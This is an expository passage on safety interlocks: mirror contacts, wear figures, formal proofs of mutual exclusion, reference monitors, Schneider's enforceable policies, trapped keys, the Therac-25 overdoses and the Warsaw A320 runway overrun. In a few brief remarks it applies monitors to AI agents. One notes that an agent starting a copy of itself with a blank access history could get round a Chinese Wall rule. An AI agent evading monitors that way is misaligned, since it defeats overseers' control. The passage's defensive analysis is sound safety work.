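Annex L covers auxiliary contacts, which carry small control currents, but not their link to a contactor's main contacts, where a weld is most likely to matter on the hoist. A separate standard, IEC 60947-4-1, covers this link with the mirror contact, which must stay open while any main contact is closed. According to the description of its circuit symbol in IEC (2003), this holds even if the main contact welds.

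Siemens describes mirror contacts and mechanically linked contacts as "absolutely equal". The principle is the same, but for contactors Siemens considers only a welded main contact, while for relays it considers welds in both make and break contacts.

On the hoist, a mirror contact deals with a fault that the linked buttons can't prevent. Suppose the forward contactor's main contacts weld:

1. The operator releases "forward", and the coil loses its current.
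2. The welded main contacts stay closed and hold the mirror contact open.
3. The operator presses "reverse". The circuit to the reverse coil runs through the open mirror contact, so the reverse contactor doesn't close.

There is no short circuit, but the hoist may still be dangerous. If all three main contacts have welded, the motor keeps turning forward and the hook keeps rising. The mirror contact can indicate a weld but can't break it.

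Designers also wire the mirror contacts of all the contactors in series to form a feedback loop, and connect it to a safety relay, which supervises the start command. The relay allows a start only if the loop is closed, meaning that every contactor has released. If a main contact welds, the loop stays open and the machine can't start again. Siemens points out that with an ordinary auxiliary contact, the loop might close despite the weld and the machine could start.

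Schaltbau describes, as an example, a test station for the electronics that drive electric cars, with a supply of up to 1,000 volts and 1,000 amperes. The door of the test chamber stays locked until the loop shows that all the contactors have returned to rest. The loop protects anyone entering the chamber, so a false signal could be fatal.

A feedback loop usually detects a weld only after the contactor has failed to open, when the load may still be connected. This is presumably one reason that, according to Siemens, IEC 60947-4-1 advises against relying on mirror contacts as the only safety mechanism. A common solution is to put a second contactor in series with the first. If one welds, the other can still cut the power, and the loop then prevents a restart until someone replaces the welded one.

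### When the main contacts are half open

In some contactors, a plunger on the armature pushes the auxiliary contact. Schaltbau warns against this design because the armature can return towards its rest position while a main contact is still welded. The auxiliary contact then closes and gives a false "open" signal. This would probably have happened with such an auxiliary contact in the pump starter from *Reversing Motor Contactors*, where one main contact stayed welded after the armature released.

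A proper mirror contact has a more limited weakness. In a three-pole contactor, one welded contact can tilt the bridge that carries the moving contacts, so the other two open only part of the way. The mirror contact correctly stays open, but an arc can continue across the small gaps at the other two, and the contactor may burn out if nothing else interrupts the current.

An open mirror contact can therefore mean either that the main contacts are fully closed or that they are stuck between open and closed. Only a closed mirror contact has a single meaning, that the main contacts are open. Schaltbau recommends a railway method that uses two auxiliary contacts, one to signal "fully closed" and one to signal "fully open". If neither signal arrives within the time a normal switching movement takes, the controller can detect that the contactor is stuck. Schaltbau sells equipment to railways and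 has an interest in promoting their standard, but the geometric argument seems sound.

The mirror contact, the simpler of the two, is usually enough for reversing a motor. The reverse contactor should stay open whether the forward one is closed or half closed, and an open mirror contact keeps it from closing in both cases.

### Wiring and tampering

The tests for linked contacts use products in "new and clean condition". They show that the design can resist a weld, but a relay that has spent ten years in a dusty cabinet may behave differently. The tests also don't cover the wiring outside the relay. If an electrician connects the wrong contact or runs a wire around the mirror contact, the interlock won't work even if the relay passes every test.

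Add-on parts are another source of mistakes. Siemens tells customers who fit their own auxiliary contact blocks to check the installation and the forced guidance. Schneider Electric recommends using the break contact built into the contactor, because nobody can remove it, even where the break contacts in the add-on block are also mirror contacts.

People can also push a contactor closed by hand, possibly with more force than a coil exerts at 110% voltage. Siemens treats this as tampering and offers either an auxiliary block, permanently fitted at the factory, that covers the moving part, or a sealable cover. Both hinder the quick check of a mechanical interlock, which involves pushing in an armature by hand. Laboratory tests cannot measure how often people deliberately disable interlocks, so that has to be studied through surveys and accident reports.

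### Putting a number on wear

Wear is easier to measure. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, uses a figure called B10D, the number of operations after which 10% of components of a given type have failed dangerously. A contact that must open fails dangerously when it stays closed.

The standard converts B10D into a mean time to dangerous failure, MTTFD:

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year)

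The 0.1 comes from the 10%. If a tenth of the components fail dangerously in a certain time and the failure rate stays constant, the average time to failure is about ten times that long.

For example, a contactor that operates 200 times a day on 250 working days a year operates 50,000 times a year. If its B10D is one million operations, a round number chosen for illustration, its MTTFD is 1,000,000 / (0.1 × 50,000) = 200 years.

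The contactor reaches a million operations after 20 years, when about one in ten would have failed dangerously, so the 200-year figure doesn't mean it will last that long. During those 20 years, a company with 1,000 of these contactors should expect about five dangerous failures a year. The formula assumes the risk is the same every year, although a worn contactor is normally more likely to fail than a new one.

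The B10D value depends on how the manufacturer tested the part. The 2016 edition of IEC 60947-5-1 added Annex N, a procedure for deriving reliability data from durability tests. Testers operate the device repeatedly, with or without a specified electrical load, and fit a statistical curve to the failures. Publishing the results is optional. The manufacturer may use engineering judgment to choose which samples represent a series of similar devices, so a figure in a catalogue may come from tests on a related model.

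Software can set the number of operations per year. A program that switched the same contactor ten times a minute, day and night, would reach a million operations in about 69 days, and the MTTFD would fall from 200 years to less than two. Frequent reversals under load would probably wear it out even faster, because the currents are higher. Even if the interlock allowed every command, together they would wear out the contacts it depends on. To prevent this, a designer would need a separate limit on how often the contactor can switch, such as a hardware timer that the program can't change.

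## What mutual exclusion can guarantee in theory

Welds, wear and excessive force can all defeat an interlock. While the hardware is intact, a short mathematical proof can establish what the interlock guarantees and under what assumptions.

### A proof that covers every controller

An interlock takes any set of commands the controller requests and lets through a permitted set. Let *R* be the requested set, *g*(*R*) the set that gets through, and *P* the list of all permitted sets. The hoist's controller can request nothing, forward, reverse, or both. *P* contains the first three. Cross-wired buttons leave those three unchanged and turn "both" into "nothing".

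The designer has to establish one fact about the hardware:

For every possible request *R*, *g*(*R*) is in *P*.

Any controller connected to the interlock requests one of the four sets at each moment. The interlock turns that request into a set in *P*, so the machine never receives a set outside *P*.

This argument holds however the controller picks its requests. The controller could be ten lines of handwritten code, a trained model with billions of parameters, or an attacker at a keyboard. If it works from camera images, the number of possible images doesn't matter, because only the commands reach the interlock. A tester has four requests to check. Ten on/off commands would give 2^10 = 1,024 requests, still few enough to test one by one.

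A blocking linkage also depends on which button is already pressed in, so its *g* takes the current state as a second input. The tester must then check every request in every state, but the argument is the same. Blocking, cancelling and cross-wired designs all give this guarantee and differ only in what they let through when both requests arrive.

Under mutual exclusion, switching something off never turns a permitted set into a forbidden one, so having everything off is always available as a fail-safe state. Other rules can lack this property. If a cooling pump must run whenever a heater is on, stopping the pump while the heater is on breaks the rule, although an interlock can still enforce it by cutting the heater's supply when the pump stops. If the pump must always run, the interlock can't enforce the rule by switching anything off.

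### What the proof assumes

Apart from intact hardware and a limit on the force acting on it, the proof has three premises.

The guarantee assumes that every path to the machine passes through the interlock. The remote hoist station violated this assumption because someone wired it to the coil side of the break contacts, so its commands bypassed *g*.

The software must not be able to alter the interlock. A lever meets this condition easily, but a table of forbidden combinations in a computer's memory meets it only if the controller can't write to that memory.

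Finally, *P* has to be right. The proof shows that the machine stays within *P*, but not that everything in *P* is harmless. On the hoist, *P* includes "reverse" by itself, even when somebody's foot is under the load.

A very similar list appeared in computer security in 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and its advisers worried that users might write programs to get at other people's data. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against what the program's user is allowed to do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for analysis and tests to show that it is correct.

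The first two requirements match the premises that the software can't alter the interlock and that every path passes through it. Anderson applied the check even to the operating system, which on most computers of the time could reach any part of the memory. Without smallness, which the proof doesn't assume, nobody could establish that *g*(*R*) is always in *P*. Operating systems already had 100,000 instructions or more, and Anderson saw no practical way to validate them. Anderson treated whether the permissions are right as a separate matter, and wanted designers to write a formal model of what "secure" means for each use and threat.

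Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, concluded that a small trusted core, or kernel, can protect physical safety by ruling out certain "faults of commission", in which a system does something harmful. This guarantee does not cover faults of omission, in which the system fails to do something necessary.

Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, worked through an example. The source code of a traffic-light controller can exceed 10 megabytes, but Ammann's kernel has only seven operations, and the rest of the software can change a light only by calling one of them. The main rule is that when two directions conflict, at least one must have a red light. The proof goes step by step:

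1. When normal operation begins, the kernel sets every light to red, so the rule holds.
2. The kernel turns a light green only if all conflicting lights are red.
3. A light can turn yellow only from green, so the conflicting lights are already red. Turning a light red can't break the rule.
4. No software outside the kernel can write to the kernel's record of the lights.

The rule therefore holds after any sequence of calls, however badly the rest of the software behaves. (A separate flashing mode uses a preset arrangement that also obeys the rule.)

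The kernel is a program, so the assumption that nobody alters it is harder to guarantee than it is for a lever. The kernel also controls only the commands, and Ammann notes that a short circuit can light conflicting signals even if the controller's commands were correct.

The formal analysis also revealed a mistake an engineer could make in the list of conflicting directions. If the engineer listed a direction as conflicting with itself, its light would have to stay red forever. This would cause no collisions, but drivers facing that light could never go.

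### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish between safety and liveness properties. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as the two contactors closing together. A violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can undo it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as every load that goes up coming down. No finite observation can prove a liveness property broken, because the good thing might still happen later.

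In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program just before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, so it can't reject a run because of what might come later or allow a violation because later steps might make up for it. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that already breaks it. Rules of this kind are called safety properties. The result applies to reference monitors, firewalls and most hardware protection described in the literature.

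One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file, which might suit an AI agent with access to private documents. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", so it needs one bit of memory. In the first state the program may do anything, but reading a file moves the monitor to the second, where sending is forbidden. The hard part is finding every way the program could send a message, since some may be buried deep in the system. The guarantee again assumes that every path passes through the interlock.

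In another example, a customer has paid for a service. The monitor can block everything the seller's program might do except deliver, but it can't stop the program from doing nothing. Similarly, a lever on the hoist can block a bad combination, but it can't make the controller stop the hook before it hits the top.

Time limits are more complicated. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment, but Schneider's monitor can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. A minimum wait is easier to enforce. Ammann's kernel prevents a yellow light from turning red until the yellow period has passed. The traffic engineer sets that period between 3 and 25.5 seconds for each direction. An interlock can also enforce a maximum when the rule only requires switching something off. A hardware timer could cut the hoist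 motor after 30 seconds of continuous lowering, which might have limited the damage from the frozen "down" button.

Some rules can only be checked by comparing different possible runs of a program. For example, whether an observer can work out a secret from a program's output depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. A monitor that sees only one run therefore can't enforce "no information leaks" exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after a secret file has been opened, but that also blocks many harmless messages.

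A kernel's rules can be made stricter until they forbid everything, so Ammann left out one that safety didn't require. Traffic lights normally stay green for a minimum time, but cutting it short isn't dangerous, and a kernel that enforced the minimum could make an approaching ambulance wait for the light to change.

Schneider's result concerns monitors that can stop a program or refuse a step. Later theoretical work found that monitors can enforce some further properties if they can also insert their own actions. On the hoist, such a monitor might lower the load when the controller fails to. But it would be a second controller, and someone would have to verify it too.

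### Two valves and one tank

Suppose two valves feed one tank, and their chemicals react violently when mixed. An interlock prevents both valves from being open at once. A controller opens valve A for ten seconds and closes it, then opens valve B for ten seconds. Both chemicals are now in the tank, although every set of commands along the way was in *P*.

The rule was about the valves, but the danger depends on what the tank contains, which depends on the past. An adequate rule needs a memory:

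| In the tank | Valve A may open | Valve B may open |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | yes |
| chemical A | yes | no |
| chemical B | no | yes |

The two valves must still never open together, and only emptying and rinsing the tank may return it to the first row. The proof works as before, with the tank's contents as the state. But the interlock now needs a reading of the contents that the software cannot falsify. If the "tank rinsed" signal comes from the controller, the guarantee depends on the controller again. A float switch at the bottom would be independent of the software, but it could detect only that the tank was empty, not that it was clean.

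Traffic lights have the same problem. Ammann replays a fault that other researchers had found in a published control program. The program switched the north–south light straight from green to red. Conflicting lights were never green at the same time, but drivers got no warning. The kernel blocks the change because it records each light's colour and when it last changed.

### Keys that enforce an order

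Trapped-key interlocks provide this kind of memory without a computer. A lock on each piece of equipment holds its key until the equipment is in a certain position, and the worker needs that key for the next step. Kirk Key Interlock Company's *Examples of Key Interlock Systems* (2019), a white paper from a manufacturer, describes a cabinet of fuses behind a locked door. Before anyone opens the door, a disconnect switch has to be open. That switch isn't built to interrupt a load current, so a circuit breaker has to open even earlier. Two keys enforce the order:

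1. The worker opens the breaker and turns the first key in its lock. A bolt now holds the breaker open, and the key comes out.
2. The first key unlocks the disconnect switch and stays trapped there. The worker opens the switch.
3. Turning the second key locks the switch open and releases that key.
4. The second key unlocks the fuse door, which holds the key until someone has closed and locked the door again.

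To restore power, the worker must repeat the steps in reverse. A worker who goes to the fuse door first has no key to open it. Padlocks and warning tags are the common alternative, but people can forget them or remove them too early.

A key is evidence of an earlier step only if the lock releases it in the right position and no other. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024) illustrates a bad installation, with a simple bolt lock on a hinged door. A worker can extend the bolt while the door is open and take the key, which then falsely indicates that the door is locked. The text reprints ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2018), a specification listed as withdrawn since December 2024. It requires a lock to hold a trapped key against a pull of up to 250 newtons, about the weight of 25 kilograms, and tells designers to expect that someone may try to extract a key with a spanner.

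One key shared between the tank's two valves would repeat the original mistake, because the worker could close valve A, take the key and open valve B. Two different keys and an exchange box would be better. The box takes in the key for valve A, waits for a preset time while the tank drains, and then releases the key for valve B. Since the box measures time and not the contents of the tank, another lock would have to ensure the drain was open.

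A program that only switches coils can't carry a key across a room, so it can't complete such a sequence by itself. However, some locks use an electromagnet to hold or release the key. If a program controls the electromagnet, that step depends on software.

### Permission that depends on past access

Reading a file can't be undone the way filling a tank can. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) formalised a rule for financial firms whose analysts must not hold inside information about two competing clients. The rule sorts files by company and companies into classes of competitors. For example, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B are in one class and Bank-A is in another.

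A new analyst may open any company's files. Opening Oil Company-A's files permanently closes Oil Company-B's to that analyst, and vice versa, but a bank's files stay available. The computer records every access in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. It grants a request for a company's file only if the user has already opened files from that company, or has opened none from any company in its class of competitors. The table must start blank, and presumably nobody may erase an analyst's row.

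Each analyst can therefore see at most one company per class, so a firm with five competing car makers as clients needs at least five analysts. Even five may not be enough, because they could all choose Oil Company-A without breaking the rule, leaving nobody to advise Oil Company-B.

Information can also leak through a second person. One analyst reads Oil Company-A's files and copies something into Bank-A's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company-B reads it. Neither has opened two competitors' files. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash added a rule that analysts may write to a company's files only if they can't read any other company's confidential data. So an analyst who has opened files from both the bank and an oil company can't write to either.

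Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that the model is too restrictive in practice because it does not distinguish people from the programs that act for them. Keeping a separate history for each program would be more flexible, but Brewer and Nash point out that a user could then reach both oil companies' data by using two programs. The objection seems fair for writing, but for reading, the history has to follow whoever ends up with the information. An AI agent that could start a copy of itself with a blank history would create the same problem.

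### At most two of three

Mutual exclusion between pairs can't express some rules about how many things can be on at once. Kirk Key Interlock Company describes a row of switchgear with four main breakers, each connecting one section to its own supply, and three tie breakers that can join neighbouring sections. If main breakers A and B are closed and the tie between them is open, each section has its own supply. If only one of those mains and the tie are closed, a single supply feeds both sections. But closing all three joins two live supplies, which the scheme is meant to prevent.

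A list of forbidden pairs can't express this rule. Each pair is sometimes needed, so the list would have to be empty, and an empty list also permits all three together. For the same reason, no set of two-way levers can enforce the rule.

Suppose there are three commands, each is permitted by itself, and switching a command off is always allowed. Nine rules meet these conditions, and pairwise exclusion can express all of them except "at most two of three". With four commands, it can express 64 of the 114 rules.

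Trapped keys solve the problem by limiting how many breakers can be closed at once. Each main breaker traps its own key while it is closed, and the tie can close only by trapping one of those two keys. Three breakers share two keys, so at most two can be closed. The full row has seven breakers and four keys, so at most four can be closed. Joining several neighbouring sections takes one fewer tie than there are sections, and each tie traps the key of one of their main breakers, so at most one of those main breakers can still be closed.

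Sentric's *Switchgear control using trapped key interlocking*, an article from another manufacturer, describes the same method for three incoming supplies and a coupler that joins two sections of switchgear. The four locks share two keys, so no more than two supplies can be on at any time.

Even where pairwise exclusion can express the rule, it needs a lot of hardware. If only one of *n* contactors may be closed, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to exclude, which is 45 pairs for ten contactors and 4,950 for a hundred. An electrical interlock needs two break contacts for each pair, so ten contactors need 90, with nine in series in every coil circuit. A single key shared among ten locks enforces the same rule, but someone has to carry it from lock to lock.

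A duplicate key would raise the limit from one to two. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text therefore allows spare keys only as replacements for lost or damaged ones and requires management to control them. It also states that even very elaborate key shapes are no substitute for a register that prevents two locks from sharing a code by accident.

### Two requests at the same moment

The blocking linkage gives priority to whichever button goes in first. Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that when two requests arrive almost together, no device can be certain to decide between them within a fixed time. The title refers to the philosopher's donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it cannot choose one.

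Let *x* be the time by which "forward" comes before "reverse", negative if "reverse" comes first. Suppose a device has a tenth of a second to settle into its "forward" or "reverse" position. It reaches "forward" when *x* is large and "reverse" when *x* is far below zero. Lamport assumes that physical devices behave continuously, so a tiny change in *x* makes only a tiny change in where the device is at the deadline. As *x* changes, that position can't go from one end to the other without passing through the middle, so for some small range of *x* the device is still between its two positions at the deadline. A later deadline narrows this range but never removes it.

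Having the device stop when it can't decide, as people often suggest, doesn't solve the problem. Lamport points out that it would then have to decide whether it was undecided, which raises the same problem again. Random vibration doesn't solve it either, since a jolt is as likely to keep a device in the middle as to push it out.

In practice, the chance that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If it halved every nanosecond, 30 more nanoseconds would make it about a billion times smaller. Computer designers use such delays. For years, though, many engineers didn't believe the problem existed, and Lamport thinks it probably made some early computers fail once or twice a week.

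What the device does while the choice is unresolved matters more for the hoist. In the earlier linkage example, where contacts close at 4 millimetres and the two buttons share 6 millimetres of travel, two people pushing equally hard would stop both buttons at 3 millimetres, with neither contact closed. The choice is still unresolved, but "neither" is in *P*, and the operators can let go and try again. With slightly unequal pushes, one contact might hover near closing, which could make its contactor chatter and wear, but the geometry still keeps the other contact open.

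An electronic circuit may not have such a harmless middle state. If 0 volts means "forward" and 5 volts means "reverse", a circuit that hasn't settled might put out 2.5 volts, which some circuits read as 0 and others as 5. Both the forward and reverse coils could then switch on. To prevent this, the designer has to make sure that any intermediate voltage switches on neither coil. The sawmill winch, which had only break contacts, lacked that protection.

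The outcome "neither" is acceptable for a motor that can safely stand still, as long as a brake holds the load. At a railway crossing, a driver must either cross ahead of the train or wait, and a driver who stops in between is on the track. Lamport also shows that if two aircraft can't stop and must both reach their destinations, some starting positions lead to a collision however the pilots steer.

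A hospital with two power supplies has a similar difficulty. The supplies must not be joined, but if neither is connected, the ventilators stop. Even if the switch always prefers the main supply, it must still determine whether that supply has failed, and the voltage may sag gradually instead of disappearing at once. A battery that carries the load during the switchover gives the switch more time, and makes it safe for neither supply to be connected until the battery runs out.

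## Accident reports and surveys of disabled interlocks

A proof about an interlock assumes that somebody installed it, gave it the right rule and left it connected. Accident reports and workplace surveys are the main evidence of how those assumptions fail.

### Two beams in one machine

The best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from late 1982. Eleven went into use in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated them, so parts of the story are missing, including most details of how AECL developed the software.

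The machine accelerated electrons and could use them in two ways. For tumours near the skin, magnets spread the narrow electron beam over a safe area, and the electrons went directly into the patient. For deeper tumours, the electrons struck a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped "flattener" evened out the X-ray beam. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that the X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of the electron mode.

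A turntable moved the parts for each mode into the beam's path. In a third position, it placed only a mirror there, and a lamp shone along the path so the operator could aim the machine with the beam off.

The high current was safe only with the target and flattener in place. It therefore had to be blocked at any other turntable position, much as the hoist's two contactors had to be kept from closing together. Manufacturers of such machines had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks for this. On the Therac-25, three small switches sent the turntable's position to a computer, and software controlled whether the beam could come on. AECL chose not to duplicate all the older hardware protection.

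A single programmer wrote the software over several years. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors. It put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at four in a billion and gave no reason for the figure.

### Six overdoses

Doctors measured radiation doses in rads at the time. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill.

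| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | loss of a breast and the use of one arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | severe hip damage; death from cancer in November |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | skin ulcer, scarring, minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | paralysis; death after five months |
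| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | about 25,000 in AECL's later test | death after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | death in April from complications (the patient also had terminal cancer) |

At Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", for "proceed", and the same thing happened. After the fifth stop the machine required a full reset to continue. Such stops were routine. At one clinic the machine reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and operators pressed "P" out of habit. Habitual approval is also a problem among people who approve AI agents' requests.

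AECL suspected a faulty position switch at Hamilton, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure. The company changed the switch logic and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When staff at Yakima later asked about a patient with a striped burn, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused the burn.

At Tyler in March 1986, the screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator pressed "P" to proceed. She couldn't see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient was getting up from the table to fetch help when the second dose hit him.

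Three weeks later the same operator saw the same message with another patient. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce it. The fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly.

### Two faults in the program

The Tyler fault needed a fast typist:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, left the other entries unchanged and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program began to set the beam for X-rays.
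2. As part of this it set several magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits throughout, but because of a misplaced instruction it stopped checking after the first pass.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom line.
4. One part of the program read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. Another part kept the beam settings for X-rays.
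5. The screen displayed "beam ready". The operator switched on the beam, and the high current reached the patient without a target or flattener in the way.

The radiation was so intense that it overwhelmed the dose sensors, which then gave a low reading. The clinic had treated more than 500 patients on the machine before this happened.

The fault behind the January 1987 overdose at Yakima was in a different routine. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, the program kept adding one to a stored number, and it checked the turntable only if that number was not zero. The number occupied a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator apparently pressed "set" when the number was zero, with the mirror still in the path of the beam. AECL repaired the fault by making the program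 store a fixed value other than zero instead of counting.

The cause of the other three overdoses is unknown, although an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the later one at Yakima.

The two faults had different causes and needed different repairs, but each produced a combination of beam current and turntable position that the machine should never have allowed. An interlock on that combination would have protected against both faults, even if nobody had found either one. Leveson and Turner write that "There is always another software bug," so they advise against treating the repair of a particular error as a cure.

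### The same fault on the Therac-20

AECL had earlier built the Therac-20 with the French company CGR. They based it on a CGR machine that worked without a computer and added one for convenience. The Therac-20 kept the mechanical interlocks and the independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. Its software and the Therac-25's were both developed from the same earlier software, and AECL also copied some Therac-20 routines into the Therac-25.

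A radiation therapy school used a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago for teaching. Whenever a new class of students started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, heard about the software fault and looked for it on the Therac-20. He found that beginners edited their entries in unusual ways, and that certain editing sequences coincided with blown fuses. The Therac-20 had the same fault as the Tyler machine, but its protective circuits kept the beam from coming on.

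The comparison resembles a natural experiment in that both machines had the same fault and only the Therac-20 had the interlocks, but the machines also differed in other ways. The Therac-25 had a higher beam energy and a new, more compact accelerator. Its designers planned for computer control from the start, whereas the Therac-20's hardware had already been used clinically without it. Different teams had also adapted the shared software. Leveson and Turner don't give the number of Therac-20s in use or the number of patients treated, so readers can't compare injury rates from their account.

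The evidence from Chicago avoids most of these problems because it comes from a single machine. Students triggered the fault repeatedly, and each time the hardware shut the machine down. This is good evidence that the circuits stopped the Tyler fault, but it doesn't show that they would have stopped the Yakima fault, since Leveson and Turner report only the Tyler fault on the Therac-20.

Failures are also more likely to be recorded when somebody was hurt. According to a US government study that Leveson and Turner cite, the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. "No injuries on the Therac-20" therefore means only that nobody connected an injury with the machine. Case reports like these can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

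The interlocks also had the drawback of reducing a potentially fatal software fault to a nuisance that nobody traced for years. The fuses at Chicago had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine. Had someone investigated, AECL might have learned of the fault before copying the software into a machine without those interlocks. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines until after the accidents.

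So the Therac-20's good record was the result of its software and interlocks together. The same would be true of the test record of a learned controller that was tested with an interlock and then moved to a machine without one. Logging every interlock trip and treating each as a possible controller fault would recover much of the lost information about the controller's faults.

### The hardware that AECL added

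In September 1985, after the Hamilton accident, an independent consultant recommended a separate sensor for the turntable position. The Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL didn't install one, and four more patients received overdoses.

In February 1987, after the last of these accidents, the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and asked AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine treatment. An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that it was "impossible" for the agency to find every way the software could fail. The FDA therefore insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable as well as repairs to the code.

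AECL's main addition was a single-pulse shutdown circuit. The beam arrived in short pulses, and the old software cut the power only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The new circuit blocks the beam after one pulse above a fixed limit, without relying on the software.

AECL also added hardware that keeps the beam off when the turntable is in the mirror position or between positions. This wouldn't have been enough at Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position but the beam current was wrong for it. Another interlock, tied to one of the beam-bending magnets, ensures that the target and flattener are in place in X-ray mode. This comes closer to the rule the designers needed, because it checks the machine's mode and the equipment in the beam together.

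The single-pulse circuit also has a gap, because it relies on the dose sensors and no sensor is in the beam when the mirror is. The position interlock presumably matters more in that case, although an AECL manager said that the changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented the last overdose too.

A later safety analysis found no dangerous path through the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection. But the code was so complex that the inspectors had little confidence in this result, and AECL agreed to add computer-independent interlocks for both functions.

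Leveson and Turner describe no overdoses after these changes, but that doesn't show that the hardware alone prevented them. AECL fixed both known software faults at the same time, made more than twenty other software changes and stopped operators from resuming treatment with a single key after a dose error.

Leveson (2017) reviewed in *The Therac-25* how far practice had improved thirty years after the accidents, and was mostly disappointed. Engineers still often replaced hardware interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, and where they kept a hardware backup, software often controlled it. Companies still assumed that software with a safe record would be safe in a new machine. Leveson has long experience of accident investigations but gives no counts, so this is expert judgement.

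She writes that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers specified but the specification is wrong. The Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors. This complicates the case for interlocks, because moving a wrong requirement from a program into a relay circuit doesn't correct it.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and couldn't stop before the end of the runway. It hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the pilots and one passenger died, and 68 people survived. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

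An A320 has three main ways to slow down after landing. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. The wheels also have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that deploy fully in flight can bring an aircraft down, so the designers made both wait for a signal that it was on the ground:

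| Device | Condition on the A320 at Warsaw |
|---|---|
| spoilers | both main landing-gear legs compressed, or the wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots |
| reversers | both main landing-gear legs compressed |
| wheel brakes (normal mode) | wheels on both main legs turning at 80% or more of a computed reference speed |

The crew had received a warning of sudden changes in the wind and approached about 20 knots faster than normal. The tailwind was well above the permitted limit. To counter a crosswind, the pilot landed with the right wing low. The right landing gear touched the 2,800-metre runway 770 metres from its start, and the left landing gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilot tried the brakes straight after the first touch, but they did not work. The spoilers and reversers began to work after the second touch, and the wheel brakes about four seconds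 after that. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 kilometres per hour).

Part of the delay came from a circular dependence. Each leg needed a load of at least 6.3 tonnes to compress, so the two together needed 12.6. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 152 knots the wings still carried most of the aircraft's weight, leaving only 7.3 tonnes on the landing gear. The spoilers would have removed that lift, but the load condition kept them down until the lift had fallen. The wheel-speed condition could also have released them, but the left wheels were still off the ground and the right ones were sliding on a film of water without spinning up.

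The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes. The crew could not override the condition. Leyman's model supports both parts. In the model, the aircraft stops at 3,160 metres. If the system had needed contact from only one main leg and the nose wheel, as on the larger A330 and A340, the aircraft would have stopped on the runway, at 2,745 metres. With the original logic but less excess speed, it would also have stopped on the runway, at 2,700 metres. Leyman had earlier connections with Airbus and had to estimate some of the aerodynamic values, so the margins of 55 and 100 metres aren't certain. He didn't think it was useful to look for a single cause.

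Software evidently enforced this interlock, although the switches on the landing-gear legs were hardware. The Main Commission calls the condition a "programme" and says the aircraft "computer" determined what counted as a landing. The distinction between hardware and software hardly matters for this accident, because a relay circuit wired to the same switches would have caused the same nine-second delay.

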